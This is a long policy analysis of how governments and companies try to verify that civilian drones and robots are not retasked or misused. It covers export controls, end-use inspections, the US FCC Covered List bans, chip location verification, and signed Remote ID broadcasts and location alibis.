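Most camera drones fall below all of these limits, some only narrowly. DJI advertises that its Matrice 400, a large business drone, can fly for up to 59 minutes and resist winds of 12 metres per second (43.2 kilometres per hour). Those figures put it one minute below the Wassenaar endurance limit and about 3 kilometres per hour below the wind limit. This may be a coincidence, but any maker can read the list and design a product to stay under its limits.

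Ground robots face even fewer restrictions. Wassenaar's entry for robots mainly covers special types, such as robots that can withstand strong radiation, so a pavement delivery robot or an ordinary humanoid normally falls outside it. Either might still contain a controlled sensor or chip.

The United States has loosened its reading of the MTCR for large military drones. Exports in Category I face a "strong presumption of denial" (Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). In 2020 the US government began treating some Category I drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres per hour as Category II, and the Biden administration kept that policy. On 15 September 2025, the State Department said it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews sales of crewed fighter aircraft (Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*). According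 to Reuters (2025), the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones.

*A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls for more radical reform and treats the spread of capable American drones and missiles to chosen partners as part of the solution to today's threats. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the State Department said its reviews would still guard against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems. The change has little direct effect on the grocery drones, which carry 2 kilograms, far below the 500-kilogram threshold. But one member removed a strong barrier to exports just by reinterpreting the rules, without any change to the agreed threshold.

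### Rules based on intended use

A catch-all rule can require a licence for an unlisted item because of who will use it or what it will be used for. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance*, a law firm's summary, notes that American catch-all rules can apply even to EAR99 goods. The European Union has a similar rule for unlisted items intended for military use in a country under an arms embargo.

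If the delivery drone could fly for only 29 minutes, it would fall below the Wassenaar limit, and the company could normally sell it to a foreign courier without a licence. But the company would need a licence if it knew that the courier would pass the drone to an embargoed army.

These export rules come closest to addressing retasking because they depend on purpose rather than range or weight. But they work only if the exporter or the government knows the purpose. US law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't claim ignorance after deliberately ignoring obvious signs. A buyer with a plausible business and a consistent story may show no such signs. And a buyer who intends to deliver parcels can change its mind a year later, when the exporter has no reason to ask again.

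### China's controls

China's export rules affect more civilian drones than America's, because most of the world's civilian drones are made in China. In September 2023, China began requiring export licences for certain drone engines, thermal cameras, radars, lasers and radios. It also put temporary controls on some higher-performance consumer drones and banned the export of any other civilian drone that the exporter knew was for military use.

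A year later, China lifted the temporary controls on consumer drones and extended the list of controlled parts. It kept the ban on exports for military use, which covers exporters who knew or should have known the purpose. A single regulation for all dual-use goods followed in December 2024, and in January 2026 China banned dual-use exports to Japan's military.

China now controls many complete drones by their intended use rather than their technical specifications. A customs officer can recognise a powerful thermal camera, but an ordinary camera drone looks the same whether the buyer is a wedding photographer or an artillery unit. Chinese law allows officials to verify end users, but China does not appear to publish how many checks they make or what they find. Outsiders therefore can't settle some disputes over supply. In May 2025, President Zelensky said China had stopped selling DJI's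 Mavic drones to Ukraine while still supplying Russia, and China denied favouring either side.

### What makers' promises are worth

A maker can also promise to keep its products out of a war. This is the weakest form of end-use control, because the maker sets the terms, judges its own compliance and loses track of the product once it is resold.

DJI made such a promise on 26 April 2022, when it suspended business in Russia and Ukraine to help ensure that nobody used its drones in combat. It also said its dealers had to agree not to sell to customers who clearly planned military use. The drones kept arriving. Russian customs records covering roughly the first year of the war show more than $12 million of drones and drone parts coming from China, including DJI products. Kazakhstan's recorded drone sales to Russia rose from nothing in 2021 to more than $1 million in 2022. On the other side,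 Ukrainian units went on using Mavics in large numbers. (Investigators can also trace parts from drones recovered on the battlefield.)

None of this proves that DJI broke its word, because a shop in a third country can sell a drone to anyone, and the buyer can carry it over a border in a rucksack. But outsiders would see much the same thing if DJI had ignored such sales, so the suspension gave them little assurance.

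In March 2022 a Ukrainian minister asked DJI to block drones that Russia was using in Ukraine. DJI answered that it could not switch off individual drones but could geofence the country if Ukraine formally asked. It said the geofence would affect every DJI drone there, which means it would have grounded Ukraine's own drones too, much as SpaceX's speed limits later hampered both armies.

The robot makers' pledge of October 2022 has similar weaknesses. Boston Dynamics, Unitree, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics and Open Robotics promised not to arm their own robots or help others to do so, to review customers' plans when possible, and to explore technical features that might reduce the risk. The companies did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement. The pledge set up no inspections, public reports or penalties.

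People have armed such robots since then. In 2023, US Marines test-fired a rocket launcher from a four-legged robot that appeared to be a Unitree Go1. In 2024, an American company began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower, apparently built on a Unitree model. That same year, Chinese soldiers showed a robot dog carrying a rifle during an exercise with Cambodia. Observers identified that robot as a Unitree too, though the company has said it doesn't sell to China's military.

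These cases show how little the pledge restrains a customer who buys the robot and then arms it, though, as with DJI, they don't show that Unitree armed a robot or helped anyone to. The technical features could have offered more than the promise itself, but no signatory has publicly demonstrated one that would let an outsider confirm that a robot sold years ago is still unarmed.

### How many buyers the US Commerce Department visits

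The US Commerce Department can send someone to check on exported goods in person. The Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that the department completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, 1,786 of them after shipment. Officers stationed at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 per cent.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) describes the steps of a check in its audit of the bureau's work on Russia and Belarus. A specialist picks a risky shipment and tries to collect the licence, invoice, shipping papers and pictures of the product. The foreign government, the company or both receive notice of the visit. An officer then goes to the shipment's final destination, checks whether the goods are there and the buyer is using them as intended, and gathers evidence such as photographs. The officer recommends a rating of "favourable" if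 the buyer is complying, "unfavourable" if there are signs of diversion or another violation, or "unverified" if the check could not be completed, perhaps because the buyer refused access or could not be found.

In fiscal years 2022 and 2023, officers carried out 676 checks that mainly concerned possible diversion to Russia or Belarus. They rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. About 20 per cent were therefore unfavourable or unverified, but specialists choose shipments that look risky, so this share can't be applied to all exports.

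The specialists don't choose checks consistently, though. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another went back five years, and most of the specialists the auditors interviewed did not know of or use the bureau's main targeting guide. The official system also lacked shipping records or other evidence for 111 of the 157 checks the auditors examined. For seven, the specialists could find no supporting documents, not even the officer's report of the visit.

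A second 2026 audit by the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General covered China and Hong Kong, where many drone parts go for assembly. The bureau made 174 post-shipment checks there for 1,786,369 exports in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 10,000. If 1,000 of those exports had gone to forbidden users and the bureau had chosen its checks at random, it would have had about a 9 per cent chance of visiting at least one of them. Good targeting could greatly improve those odds, so the first audit's findings are more worrying than the small number of visits.

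Even an approved check might not happen. Of the 642 checks on exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, 99 remained open in the system, and nobody had carried out 23 of those. The bureau's managers learned this from the auditors and accepted both of their recommendations for closer supervision.

A government can also obstruct a visit to a company on its territory. Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)* summarises the stricter policy the United States adopted in response in October 2022. If officials can't complete a check, the company may go on the Unverified List, which makes it harder to buy American goods. If the host government then blocks the check for another 60 days, the bureau starts proceedings to add the company to the Entity List, which generally means sellers need a licence to supply it.

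Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 the next year. The threat of losing American supplies probably helped, but China also lifted its strict pandemic controls during that period, which may explain part of the increase.

### Blue Lantern and Germany's inspections

The State Department checks commercial exports of defence equipment through a separate programme, Blue Lantern, which would cover an American military drone but not an ordinary delivery drone. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that the department started more than 390 checks in 82 countries in fiscal year 2025 and closed more than 350. The department judged 27 per cent of the closed cases unfavourable, down from more than one-third the year before.

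The most common reason for an unfavourable result was a refusal to cooperate, in 55 cases. In 20, officials could not confirm the order or the delivery, and in nine they could not confirm that the foreign party existed. Five cases involved a lack of secure storage facilities. The failure rate is much higher than the 6 per cent that the Commerce Department rated unfavourable in its Russia-related checks, but the two are not directly comparable because Blue Lantern counts a refusal to cooperate as unfavourable, while the Commerce Department would normally call it unverified.

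Problems that the US State Department finds may go unreported outside the department. GAO (2025), the audit office of the US Congress, found that the department had reported three end-use violations to Congress since 2019, but could not show that it had determined whether most of the other incidents it knew about met the legal test for reporting.

Germany inspects far fewer recipients. The German government reports that in 2025 its officials visited state recipients in Indonesia, India, Singapore and Brazil. They checked whether small arms and light weapons from Germany were still held by the government body that had promised to keep them. The recipient must agree to a possible visit before Germany grants the export licence. A country that breaks its promise or refuses the visit generally gets no more German weapons of war until it corrects the problem.

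GKKE (2025), a body representing Germany's main churches, counts 12 checks between 2017 and 2023, none of which led to a complaint. Germany inspected recipients in seven countries in 2024 but has not published the results. The lack of complaints may mean that the recipients kept their promises. It may also mean that recipients willing to accept inspections are the ones least likely to cheat, in which case requiring them to agree helps screen out riskier buyers before any inspection takes place. GKKE cites a newspaper report that the prospect of an inspection put off one Arab customer.

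GKKE wants Germany to consider inspecting larger weapons and other military equipment too. Drones would be harder to inspect than rifles because their software can be changed. An inspector who finds a rifle in the right armoury, with the right serial number, has learned nearly everything that matters about it.

### What an inspector would see at the courier firm

Suppose an American officer visits the foreign courier that bought the 50 drones. The officer counts 50 machines, matches their serial numbers to the invoice, looks for added equipment and watches several deliveries. These checks are good evidence that the drones reached the declared buyer and were doing the declared work that day. If 20 were missing, the officer would notice, and the courier would have to account for them.

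The evidence is weaker for other days. The courier knew about the visit in advance, and 50 small drones fit in a van, so it could have brought them back from somewhere else. Software is even harder to verify. The auditors describe evidence such as shipping papers, photographs and emails, which don't show what firmware a drone is running. An officer could compare each drone's firmware hash with a reference value, if the maker supplied one, but the drones might install an update that evening, and a new mission wouldn't change the firmware at all.

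The exporting government could attach further conditions to the licence. It could require the courier to keep remote attestation switched on, so that a verifier could check the firmware between visits, and to share flight records, which would help it check what missions the drones fly. Both conditions would need suitable hardware and a buyer willing to accept foreign monitoring of its business. A buyer who found them too intrusive could probably find another supplier.

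### Location checks on AI chips

The closest model for technical verification of exports comes from the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems. The United States restricts their sale to China, and smuggling has been a serious problem. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion of servers made by the US company Super Micro to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security helped investigate the case. The servers had supposedly been tracked, but only through paper controls.

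Under the main proposal, a chip would help prove where it is. The chip signs a random number from a trusted server, as in remote attestation, but the server also times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 3,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area. The result depends on the signing key staying inside the chip.

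Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require location verification on exported advanced chips. That July, the White House recommended exploring the idea in its AI Action Plan, and in December Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, said it had built location software that customers could choose to install. The law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security planned to carry out the action plan's export measures by the end of fiscal year 2026. No US rule in force appears to require exported chips to report their location.

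The method would suit drones less well. A chip in a data centre has a fast connection and stays in one building for years, so an unexpected move is suspicious. A delivery drone moves all day and may take 50 milliseconds to answer over a mobile network, which would show only that it was within 7,500 kilometres of the server. Satellite positioning is far more precise, but the checker has to trust the drone's receiver and the software that reports its position. Some version of the check could still reveal that a drone licensed for one continent was on another, but it could not distinguish a delivery from an attack in the city where the drone was supposed to be.

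## Does banning foreign suppliers replace verification?

A ban on foreign suppliers can remove the need to check only one party, the foreign maker, and only for machines it keeps out of the country. Every other drone and robot stays as hard to check as before. Some governments have chosen bans anyway, largely because no test can show what a maker will put in its next update.

### The argument for excluding the maker

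The case for a ban has five premises:

1. A maker can change a machine after selling it, by sending an update.
2. Some governments can legally order a maker to do so.
3. A buyer can't rule out a hidden function by testing, and a clean result doesn't cover the next update.
4. The possible harm is so serious that even a small chance of it is unacceptable.
5. The buyer can get suitable machines from somebody else at a tolerable cost.

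If all five hold, the buyer should exclude any maker that such a government can command.

In a determination included in the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), a group of US government agencies wrote that some foreign legal systems can compel companies to hand over live flight data or to change a drone's behaviour through remote updates. They added that the US government has "no assurance" that foreign states will not withhold updates, tamper with specific devices or subtly degrade them. They feared that a foreign state might disable the drones of US public safety agencies or coordinate swarms of privately owned ones.

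OnDefend's tests of DJI's drones showed that testing has limits, but buyers may not easily find another supplier because DJI dominates the market.

But the argument justifies excluding only makers whose governments might give such an order. The agencies referred to "certain legal regimes in foreign countries", yet they recommended listing drones from every foreign country, including close US allies. They justified the wider ban partly by arguing that the United States needs its own drone industry in case of war.

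### Drones and robots on the Covered List

Nearly every device that emits radio signals needs FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell it in the United States. The FCC does not authorise new models of equipment on its Covered List. Security agencies decide what goes on the list, because the law requires the FCC to add equipment that they determine poses an unacceptable risk.

On 22 December 2025 the FCC added foreign-made drones and their critical components to its Covered List. The components include flight controllers, radios, navigation systems, ground stations, cameras, batteries, motors and any associated software. A flight controller is an obvious place to hide a harmful function, but a simple electric motor has no software to alter, so including motors makes more sense as support for American factories than as protection against retasking.

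The FCC made the first exemptions on 7 January 2026, acting on a Pentagon determination. *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Exemption of Certain Uncrewed Aircraft* (2026) gives a different reason for each of the two exempt groups. The Pentagon exempted drones and parts on its Blue UAS list because they had passed "rigorous penetration testing" and other checks. It exempted products that meet the Buy American standard because they support domestic industry. The standard requires that a product be manufactured in the United States and that domestic components make up more than 65 per cent of its total component cost.

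The Blue UAS exemption relies on testing, which the case for a ban treats as insufficient. This isn't quite a contradiction, because the programme also checks where parts come from. The Buy American exemption requires no security test at all. Both exemptions were due to end on 1 January 2027, and the government later extended them by a year. (It has since exempted toy drones and proposed a sales ban on older "military-grade" models.)

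On 28 July 2026 the FCC added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices". Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters*, a law firm's summary, gives the definition. A covered robot:

- moves or navigates on the ground
- works at a distance from a human operator or supervisor
- weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station
- has a sensor that perceives its surroundings
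- has a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second
- runs on software, on board or elsewhere, that controls its navigation, data collection or remote commands

The FCC's listing of foreign-produced advanced robotic devices covers humanoids, warehouse robots and pavement delivery robots. It also includes robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). It excludes fixed industrial robots, some medical devices, connected road vehicles and machines that fly, run on rails or work underwater.

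According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* (2026), the agencies warned that hostile actors could "remotely commandeer" robots or use them to spy on Americans. Their best evidence was an incident in which someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000. The incident is good evidence that connected robots can be insecure, but not that a maker acted under government orders. An American company could leave the same kind of flaw in its product. Paganini (2026), in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*, describes the listing as preventive and notes that it identifies no confirmed campaign against robots in use.

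### Where a robot is made and who controls it

The robot listing defines "foreign-produced" by the Buy American standard, so a robot's status depends on where the company builds it and what the parts cost. *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, from the law firm Sidley, notes that foreign design and development no longer disqualify a product. A Chinese company could therefore design a robot, write its firmware and keep the signing key, and still avoid the ban by building the robot in Ohio from mostly American parts. The ban would apply to an American company that builds its robots in Canada, even if it keeps its key in California.

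This is a serious mismatch if the worry is quiet retasking, because whoever can sign and send a fleet's updates can change what it does. The parts test has a similar weakness because it measures cost, and the computer or radio that matters most for security may be among the cheaper components.

A newer rule partly fills this gap. Since 13 October 2026 the FCC has refused authorisation to certain products with "logic-bearing" components from companies named on the Covered List. The agency soon blocked two products that contained parts from HiSilicon, a subsidiary of Huawei, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup*. The rule does not cover parts from foreign companies that the list doesn't name.

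### What a foreign maker must show to get an exemption

A foreign maker can apply for conditional approval, which exempts a product from the list. The Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can approve drones, but only the Pentagon can approve robots.

For robots, applicants must disclose their ownership, their suppliers and the countries where they designed the machine and wrote its software. They must also submit a plan for moving production to the United States, including the workers they will hire, the factory space they will add and the money they will invest. According to Sidley, a company officer must certify the application, the maker must report progress every quarter, and applications close on 1 January 2028.

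Under these requirements, the government learns a good deal about a company but little about what its firmware does. The Pentagon may also test the machines, but the public can't tell whether it does. The first drone approvals, in March 2026, covered aircraft from SiFly, ScoutDI and Verge, and radios, controllers and security software from Mobilicom. Wiley's *FCC Drone Ban Update Roundup* (2026) reports that the FCC did not publish the applications or any promises the makers had made. Customers therefore can't see why the government accepted the risk.

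### Why foreign makers can still send updates

An FCC rule that took effect in December 2025 bars makers from modifying equipment on the Covered List, even equipment the FCC had already authorised. Without an exception, the rule would have blocked security fixes for foreign drones and robots already in use. This would have had the same effect as a foreign state withholding updates, which the agencies had warned might happen.

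The FCC therefore waived the rule for drone software in January 2026 for one year. In May it extended the waiver to at least 1 January 2029 and broadened it to cover some larger software changes. It granted robots the same relief on the day it listed them. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) limits the relief to updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers", but it treats any update that keeps a device working as meeting that condition.

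The waiver is sensible, since owners of the 16 DJI models with flaws disclosed in August 2026 needed new firmware. But it also allows what the ban's supporters fear most, a harmful software update from the maker, to reach drones already in use. Makers generally don't have to tell the FCC about smaller changes, which it calls Class I. They must file test results for larger ones, but these categories concern a device's radio performance, not where the new software might send a drone. A harmful update would break the waiver's terms, and quite possibly nobody outside the company would know.

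Hardware changes still require special permission. Intel requested it because it feared that robots in its US chip factories would miss equipment updates (Hess (2026), *Intel requests FCC waiver from US foreign robot ban*). On 22 October 2026 the FCC granted a one-year waiver, the first for robots, to avoid disrupting chip manufacturing for Intel's customers (Reuters (2026), *FCC grants Intel waiver for foreign-made robotic devices*). Granting a waiver for that reason is different from finding that the robots are safe.

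### The connected-vehicle rule

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a more targeted rule for cars, covering the systems that connect a vehicle to outside networks and the software that lets it drive itself. Companies may not knowingly import or sell cars with this technology if its supplier has specified links to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027 and the hardware ban with model year 2030. The rule also applies to cars that a carmaker under Chinese or Russian control builds in the United States, so it fits the argument about government orders more closely than the robot listing does.

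Carmakers and hardware importers must send the department a declaration of conformity, normally every year, certifying that they have made no forbidden imports or sales and have checked their supply chains. They must keep the supporting records for ten years and produce them on request. The department dropped an earlier plan to require a full list of hardware and software components with each declaration.

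A false declaration exposes the company to penalties, which gives it a reason to question its suppliers. But the declaration is the company's own account of who supplied the technology, and the public normally can't see the records behind it. The declaration also doesn't describe what the software does. The rule excludes low-level firmware that mainly controls a particular piece of hardware, as well as most open-source software.

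Neither the Commerce rule nor the robot listing covers heavy connected vehicles. The rule stops at 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), so it would not cover city buses like the one Ruter tested in Oslo, and the listing excludes connected vehicles of any weight. Sidley notes that the Commerce Department plans to deal with commercial vehicles separately. More recently, though, the government has shifted to relying on the FCC's list for this kind of restriction, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026).

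### What other governments have done

India banned imports of complete foreign drones in February 2022, with exceptions for defence, security and research. It still allowed imports of parts, so a drone assembled in India could contain a foreign flight controller. Japan tightened security checks on government drone purchases from 2021 but did not restrict private buyers. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, including drones and connected vehicles.

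Lithuania's approach to energy equipment may be more useful for fleets than a ban on suppliers. Since May 2025 it has barred companies from countries it considers a threat, including China, from remotely controlling larger solar, wind and battery installations. Owners can keep Chinese equipment if they cut off that access. Singapore has a similar rule that authorised staff must update electric buses by cable. Both measures restrict the maker's access while letting operators keep the machines, but somebody has to confirm that no other connection remains.

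China has had the same worry about American products. From 2021 it kept Tesla cars away from some military and government sites. In 2024 Tesla's Chinese-built models passed a data-security assessment, and the company said local authorities had lifted restrictions. This shows that a government can replace an exclusion with a test, but the test covered how the cars handled data, which is easier to check than what a future update might do.

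### Objections to the US bans

DJI and other critics object that the US government has restricted drones without publicly identifying a specific flaw. The FCC did not name the agencies behind the robot determination. When reporters asked about the assessments, an official referred them to the documents already online, according to Nextgov's *FCC blocks approval of new foreign-made robots, power inverters*. The case for a ban doesn't depend on finding a flaw, but that also means no test result could clear a foreign maker.

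Critics also see the bans as protection for domestic industry. The agencies hardly hide this aim, and the requirement to promise factories and jobs is hard to explain otherwise. *Tip of the Spear* (Goel, Inman and colleagues, 2026) calls the Covered List a tool of "security-driven industrial policy" that is hard to undo in court. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association that opposes the FCC's 2026 listings, estimates that they could cost $5.3 billion over five years, though that figure also covers other products, such as routers. Project DISCO makes the stronger point that equipment from a close ally doesn't pose the same security risk.

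A domestic drone industry has some security value, since a country that can't make its own drones depends on others in a war. But that doesn't show that American-made drones are harder to retask.

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which supports the bans, objects in *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) that thousands of previously authorised devices remain. Shops can generally keep selling models that already had approval, although the FCC quietly revoked some recent approvals for the Chinese drone makers DJI and Autel in January 2026. In July it proposed ending sales of older equipment from nine other companies, including the farm-drone maker XAG. Even if those sales ended, owners could keep flying the drones they had (sUAS News, *FCC Drone Import & Marketing Ban*, 2026).

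### DJI's two court cases

DJI is challenging its inclusion on two separate US lists. In February 2026 it asked the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court to overturn its inclusion on the Covered List. DJI (2026) argued that the FCC had exceeded its powers, skipped required procedures and violated the Fifth Amendment, which protects against unfair government action. The FCC asked the court to dismiss the case because one of its bureaus had made the decision and the full commission had not yet reviewed it. In an April filing, DJI (2026) replied that the order was final and had immediately blocked it from selling new products. At that stage the two sides were arguing about whether the court could hear the case, not whether the drones were dangerous.

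The other case concerns the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Listing bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company but doesn't ban shops from selling its products. On 14 August 2026 the appeals court in Washington rejected three of DJI's four arguments, including its claim that it was denied due process. The court also upheld the finding that DJI received certain assistance from the Chinese government, as DroneLife reports.

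DJI won on the remaining point. The lower court had relied only on unclassified material to conclude that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. Godoy and Freifeld (2026) report in *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon's blacklist* that the appeals court found "no publicly stated rationale" for the Pentagon's belief. The appeals court sent the case back and allowed the lower court to examine the classified record. DJI stays on the list in the meantime.

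Under the ruling, either public evidence must support the Pentagon's conclusion or a judge must review the secret evidence. That is better than taking the Pentagon's word, because a judge is independent of both sides. But the public may learn only whether the judge found the evidence sufficient. The evidence concerns DJI's links to China's defence industry, so a win for either side wouldn't show whether DJI's firmware contained a hidden function.

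### Who could still retask the fleet

If the delivery company bought its 1,000 foreign-made drones before December 2025, the ban has changed little. It can keep flying them, and the maker can keep sending updates until at least 2029. The company can generally buy more of the same model, though Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) notes that a new variant would need fresh authorisation.

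If the company replaces them all with drones that an American firm designs, builds and updates, the foreign maker can no longer retask the fleet through its own updates. That is a stronger guarantee than any laboratory could give, but the American maker now has the same power. US authorities can search its offices, question its staff and prosecute them, so they have some reason to trust it more. A foreign government that buys the same drones has no such powers, and it might reasonably worry about what the US government could order the maker to do.

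An intruder can use a flaw, a stolen key or a misused account to get into American products as well as foreign ones. SolarWinds, whose software was hacked in 2020, is an American company. A ban may keep out some badly secured foreign products, but a security test would do that more directly and also cover domestic ones.

The ban doesn't restrict what the owner or a later buyer does with a drone. Either can load a new mission onto an American drone or attach new equipment to it as easily as they could with a Chinese one. The FCC's public database shows whether a model is authorised, but not where a particular drone has flown or what it carried.

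## Can misuse be detected and proved afterwards?

Investigators can often work out which drone was involved in an incident and what software it was running, especially if they recover the drone. Proving who sent it is harder, because the owner or the maker usually holds the relevant records. Good evidence can help convict someone, clear an innocent company or justify grounding the rest of a fleet, but it comes too late to prevent the first harm.

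### What a drone broadcasts

Now that DJI's geofences only warn pilots in most countries, authorities there depend more on Remote ID to find out who is flying where. Under the US rule, a drone with built-in Remote ID broadcasts the following at least once a second:

- its serial number, or a temporary number that stands in for it
- its position, height and speed
- the position and height of the control station
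- the time
- whether it is in an emergency

Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which reports the take-off point instead of the control station's position. The signals use Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, so anyone within range can read them with a suitable phone app. They contain no names or addresses, and the FAA says only it and law enforcement agencies can match a broadcast to a registration record.

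The Remote ID rule applies to every drone that needs FAA registration, according to the FAA's *Remote ID Talking Points* (2023). That includes all drones flown under Part 107 (the main rules for commercial flights) and hobby drones over 0.55 pounds (250 grams). A 200-gram drone therefore needs Remote ID if its owner inspects roofs for money, but not if the owner flies it for fun. People can also fly without Remote ID in FAA-approved areas, mostly model-aircraft fields. The magazine FLYING lists further exceptions for some research and home-built drones, and reports that pilots who break the rule risk losing their licence and being fined up to $27,500. The European Union requires Remote ID in most of its drone classes, but not in C0, the lightest, or C4, which mainly covers model aircraft.

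All 1,000 delivery drones would have to broadcast their serial numbers. If one hovered outside a school, a parent could read its number on a phone, and the police could use it to trace the drone to the company. But the broadcast doesn't include the drone's mission or cargo, so the parent couldn't tell whether it was there to make a delivery.

The broadcast is also weak evidence in court, because the standard message has no signature. If a police receiver near a burglary records the serial number of drone 417, the drone may have been there, or somebody else may have transmitted its number. Researchers have shown that such false broadcasts are possible. An innocent company could have trouble proving that its number was faked, and a guilty company could make the same claim. The receiver also records nothing from a drone that doesn't broadcast. Sharifi and colleagues call Remote ID "highly unsecured"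 and point out that the civilian GPS signals most small drones use to navigate are unencrypted.

### Adding signatures to the broadcast

The Internet Engineering Task Force has addressed the missing signature in a series of documents on the Drone Remote ID Protocol (DRIP). RFC 9374, from 2023, defines a new kind of identifier, and RFC 9575, from 2024, explains how drones can sign what they broadcast. The scheme works like this:

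1. Each drone has a secret key and a matching public key. Its identifier contains a hash of the public key, so an impostor with a different key can't convincingly use the same identifier.
2. A registry signs a statement that it has registered the drone's key.
3. The drone broadcasts this statement from time to time. A receiver that already has the registry's public key can check it without an internet connection.
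4. The drone also signs a list of hashes of its recent messages. The receiver compares the list with the messages it heard.

One signature on a list can cover several Remote ID messages, which saves space. An ordinary message is 25 bytes long and the signature is 64, so signing each message separately would more than triple the amount of data.

With DRIP, the police would have good evidence that the message near the burglary came from whoever held drone 417's key. If the key were locked inside the drone's hardware, the company would struggle to blame an impostor. If the company could copy the key, the evidence would still point to the company, but not necessarily to that drone.

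A signature doesn't prove that the position is true, because a drone can sign a wrong one. Several receivers could check the position by comparing when the same signal reached each of them. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so the receivers' clocks would have to agree very closely. No aviation authority is publicly known to require DRIP signatures, and most Remote ID evidence will remain unsigned until one does.

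### Proving where a drone has not been

*AliDrone* (Liu, Hojjati and colleagues, 2018) describes a way for an operator to prove that a drone stayed out of a forbidden zone. The main concern was cameras over private homes. A property owner registers a circular zone with an auditor, which could be a local FAA office, and the operator asks the auditor for a list of zones before each flight. During the flight, a protected part of the processor reads the drone's position from satellite navigation and signs it with a key that the operator can't reach. The operator submits the signed readings afterwards.

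The auditor then has to work out where the drone could have gone between readings. Liu and colleagues use a speed limit of 100 miles per hour, or about 45 metres per second. The drone could have visited a place between two readings only if:

distance from the first reading to the place + distance from the place to the second reading ≤ 45 × seconds between readings

The places that satisfy this rule form an ellipse around the two readings. If the readings are 2 seconds and 40 metres apart, and the drone could have travelled up to 90 metres in that time, then at the midpoint it could have been up to √(45² − 20²) ≈ 40 metres to the side. The alibi therefore holds if the nearest zone begins 50 metres to the side, but if the zone begins 30 metres away, the drone needs to take readings more often. With readings 1 second and 20 metres apart, it could have strayed at most about 20 metres to the side.

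The drone therefore takes fewer signed readings when it is far from any zone. Liu and colleagues tested this by driving a car with a satellite receiver and replaying the recorded route through their prototype, a Raspberry Pi computer. On a 12-minute drive away from an airport zone, the system needed 14 signed readings, compared with 649 when it took one per second. On a one-mile drive past 94 houses, each with its own zone, it used about 1.6 per cent of the computer's processing capacity and 3.27 megabytes of memory.

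This low overhead depended on 1,024-bit keys, which US government standards had already ruled out for new signatures. With 2,048-bit keys, the computer couldn't keep up with the five readings a second needed on the densest streets. Newer kinds of signature, such as the one DRIP uses, need much less computation and would probably solve this problem.

The burden of proof may be harder to fix. Under the paper's rules, the operator must show that the drone could not have entered a zone, and the auditor treats any gap in the alibi as a violation. On the residential drive, the satellite receiver missed one update when the car was 25 feet from a zone. The auditor would have counted this as a violation even though the car had stayed outside.

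Liu and colleagues also assume that the satellite receiver is trustworthy and that nobody is feeding it false signals. They acknowledge that this is especially hard to ensure when the suspect owns the drone, and they recommend building the receiver into the hardware. As with attestation, the auditor must trust that the manufacturer kept no copy of the key. Five years later, Fu et al. (2023) still described reliably proving a drone's location as a critical challenge.

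An alibi has the same gap as a geofence, because delivery drones could misuse their cameras or cargo anywhere on their normal routes and still submit flawless records.

### What a recovered drone reveals

Arms control researchers have a similar problem with autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that inspectors should focus on checking how weapons are used rather than how they are made. Inspectors can look for the special materials and large machines that a nuclear programme needs, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like a remotely controlled one, and the difference may be a single software setting.

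Watching the weapons in use can provide some evidence of whether they make their own decisions. A drone that reacts faster than any person could is probably doing so, and so are hundreds of drones that adapt together to unexpected events. Kallenborn concedes that large numbers alone are weaker evidence, because someone might have programmed all the routes in advance.

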